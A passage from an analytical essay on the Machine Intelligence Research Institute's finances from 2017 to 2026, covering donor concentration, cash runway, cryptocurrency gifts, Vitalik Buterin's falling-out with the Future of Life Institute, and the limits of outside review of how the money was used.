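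The second calculation has a different weakness. It assumes a level of spending that MIRI would probably never have reached without Open Philanthropy's grants, which paid for much of its growth. If MIRI had kept spending at its 2018 level of about $3.7 million a year, it would have had about $5.7 million at the end of 2020, even without those grants. It would have survived to receive the 2021 gifts, which alone would have paid for more than five years at that level of spending.

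Open Philanthropy's grants funded MIRI's growth, and the 2021 cryptocurrency gifts let it stay large after those grants stopped, so neither source deserves credit for the whole period.

### Independence from 2017 to 2026

The table shows the four measures of independence at four dates. For 2026, it treats Moskovitz as the main funder because MIRI has announced no recent grant from Open Philanthropy. The 2026 shares cover the December 2025 fundraiser and the two gifts that followed.

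| Measure | End of 2017 | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder's share of donations | 21% | 57–69% | 17% | 61% |
| Runway if nobody gave again | 43 months | 15 months | 52 months | 40 months |
| Restrictions | Less than 1% of net assets | None on Open Philanthropy's grant | About 48% of net assets | Less than 2% of net assets, before the new gifts |
| Share of donations from cryptocurrency holders | At least 46% | Not published | At least 79% | At least 18% |

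The 2020 figure is a range because MIRI's tax return has a higher total for that year's donations than its December update, which came out before the year was over. The 18 per cent for 2026 assumes that the anonymous donor of $2.9 million was the Ethereum investor on MIRI's list of large contributors.

The first cryptocurrency gifts gave MIRI a good deal of independence, but it gave up much of that between 2017 and 2020 in order to grow. Its net assets rose by a quarter over that period, while its annual spending grew to more than three and a half times its 2017 level. If spending had stayed at that level, MIRI's reserves at the end of 2020 would have lasted 54 months instead of 15.

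The restriction on the MKR money would have done little harm, though it looks severe in the table. Each year, $2.5 million of the gift became available. If every donor had stopped giving at the end of 2021 and MIRI had kept spending $6.8 million a year, it would still have had about $2.6 million in usable money at the end of 2024, just before it could use the rest of the gift.

By 2026 MIRI had sold nearly all its cryptocurrency, but it still shared a financial risk with a major donor. Most of its financial assets were in shares, and Moskovitz's wealth comes from technology companies, so a crash in technology stocks could shrink MIRI's reserves and make Moskovitz, its largest recent donor, poorer at the same time.

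### Gifts that follow cryptocurrency prices

MIRI couldn't have planned on these gifts. From 2017 to 2025 it received about $24 million in traceable cryptocurrency donations, an average of more than $2.6 million a year. But more than 80 per cent of this came in a single month, and without that month the average is about $0.4 million. MIRI thinks it does better with cryptocurrency donors in boom years, but it can't control when those happen.

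However, irregular income can pay for regular spending if the charity sells the coins and saves the proceeds. The MKR gift provided at least $2.5 million a year for five years, whatever happened to the market. Open Philanthropy's support was less steady. It rose from $0.5 million in 2016 to about $4.4 million in 2021, and then apparently stopped.

The objection is more serious for plans that would outlast the reserves. In 2021 MIRI could safely hire someone for three years but not promise to maintain a large research group for ten. When a grant ends, a charity can apply for another, and Open Philanthropy had told MIRI roughly what it wanted to see, but nobody could have told MIRI how to get another $15 million in MKR.

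### A few donors in place of one

One investor gave 78 per cent of the money MIRI received from the two 2021 gifts. By then, this investor had given MIRI more in total than Open Philanthropy had, so MIRI might seem to have just exchanged one powerful funder for another.

But a donor's influence depends on how much more the charity expects that donor to give. Suppose MIRI thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would renew a two-year grant of $8.8 million, and a 10 per cent chance that the investor would make another gift of $15 million. Offending Open Philanthropy would cost MIRI an expected $7 million, compared with $1.5 million for offending the investor. The investor would have had much less influence despite having given more. These odds are invented, but MIRI had received a grant from Open Philanthropy in four of the previous five years, while the investor's only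 other known gift was several years old.

A large one-time gift gives a charity more freedom than the same amount in instalments. But the donor has little say if the charity later does something the donor dislikes. Buterin has had this experience with another organisation.

### Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) half of the Shiba Inu tokens he had left after selling some for Ether. He wrote on X in March 2026 that he had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for them, because so few people were trading the tokens (summarised in Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy fund*). FLI got about $500 million, which would cover MIRI's planned 2026 budget for more than 60 years.

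FLI had shown Buterin a plan to address the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and to promote peace and better public reasoning. It later made cultural and political campaigning its main method. By his account, FLI justified the change by saying that general AI was approaching quickly and that FLI had to compete with the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

Buterin disagreed with the new approach. He wrote that large, well-funded political campaigns could provoke a backlash and produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. One of his examples was FLI's work on biological risks, which relies heavily on making AI models and DNA-synthesis equipment refuse dangerous requests. He thought people would easily get around such limits, and that governments might then ban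 open-source AI and eventually help one supposedly trustworthy company dominate everyone else. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt national security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger.

He still praised some of FLI's work, specifically its research on how to stop AI from concentrating power and a declaration on "pro-human AI" that had united people from different countries and political camps.

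Buterin had raised his concerns with FLI several times before he went public, but FLI had kept to its new approach. It evidently wasn't bound to carry out the plan that had won him over. His remaining options were to criticise FLI in public and to spend other money on what he preferred. CryptoPotato reported that he had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and other defensive technology.

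Buterin would have no more control over the Ether he gave MIRI, since MIRI reported no conditions on it and sold it years ago. But his public criticism could hurt MIRI more than it hurt FLI. FLI had raised enough from one gift to ignore unhappy donors for a long time. MIRI has much less money, and several of its largest donors made their fortunes in Ethereum, where Buterin's opinion is unusually influential.

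It is unclear what he thinks of MIRI's own turn to politics. Neither account of his March post mentions MIRI, and his objections to FLI only partly apply to MIRI. MIRI wants a halt that binds every company and government, which is very different from helping one company win. But to enforce it, governments would have to monitor advanced computer chips around the world, and he might well think that gave them too much power.

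On the other hand, Buterin himself proposed something similar in January 2025. He said the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous, Bitcoinist reported. The system would have to switch all devices on or off together, so that nobody could secretly exempt a favoured company. He admitted that persuading countries to agree would be very hard. He proposed a temporary emergency measure, while MIRI wants a halt to last until people understand how to build superintelligence safely. Still, the proposal suggests that he objects to some kinds of political control over AI much more than others.

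### Donors from the same circles

Buterin learned about effective altruism from some of the same writers who had influenced Open Philanthropy's staff and MIRI's early supporters. If all these people read the same blogs and trust the same experts, a change of opinion in their community could lead several donors to stop funding MIRI at once, even if the donors' investments are unrelated.

The timing of the gifts is some evidence that these donors judged MIRI for themselves. The investor's $1.01 million gift in May 2017 came less than a year after Open Philanthropy published its doubts about MIRI's research. Buterin's first large gift is less informative, because it came two months after Open Philanthropy increased its support. The 2021 gifts came five months after MIRI announced that its main research programme had largely failed, when a cautious grantmaker might have waited for a new plan.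 There is also little evidence that effective altruists directed Buterin's money to MIRI.

These donors' support did not depend on Open Philanthropy's judgement of MIRI, but it probably did depend on the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Their money let MIRI choose between mathematics, secret experiments and political campaigning. If MIRI had decided that AI was safe, it would probably have lost the support of both the Ethereum donors and Open Philanthropy.

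### Money without outside review

Open Philanthropy asked far more of MIRI than the cryptocurrency donors are known to have asked. It had experts review MIRI's research, set out what might persuade it to renew its grant, and later expected MIRI to raise half of its budget elsewhere. The only demand MIRI has reported from its large cryptocurrency donors is the yearly limit on spending the MKR money. Some of these donors may have asked MIRI questions in private, but other donors couldn't learn from the answers.

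MIRI's leaders later came to share one of Open Philanthropy's main doubts about agent foundations. A charity that can easily raise money elsewhere can dismiss a funder's doubts for years.

But reviews did not prevent MIRI's most expensive mistake, the private research programme it planned, carried out and abandoned between 2017 and 2020. MIRI spent about $19.6 million in those years, and Open Philanthropy's general support paid for about half of that. Cryptocurrency gifts over the same period equalled about a fifth of the spending, and MIRI saved part of them. Open Philanthropy explained its 2020 grant in a few sentences, so by then its funding came with little more public scrutiny than Buterin's.

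The objection fits the years after 2021 much better. MIRI changed its purpose and much of its staff while relying mostly on money it had already received. Its donors had no regular opportunity to judge the new plan until its December 2025 fundraiser, which MIRI called "especially important for informing our future plans".

The fundraiser fell well short of its target, which would have forced MIRI to spend much of 2026 looking for more money. Then two donors gave $12.9 million, more than four times the shortfall, so MIRI no longer had to persuade the donors who had not given. The two donors may have examined MIRI's work carefully, but neither has published a review of it.
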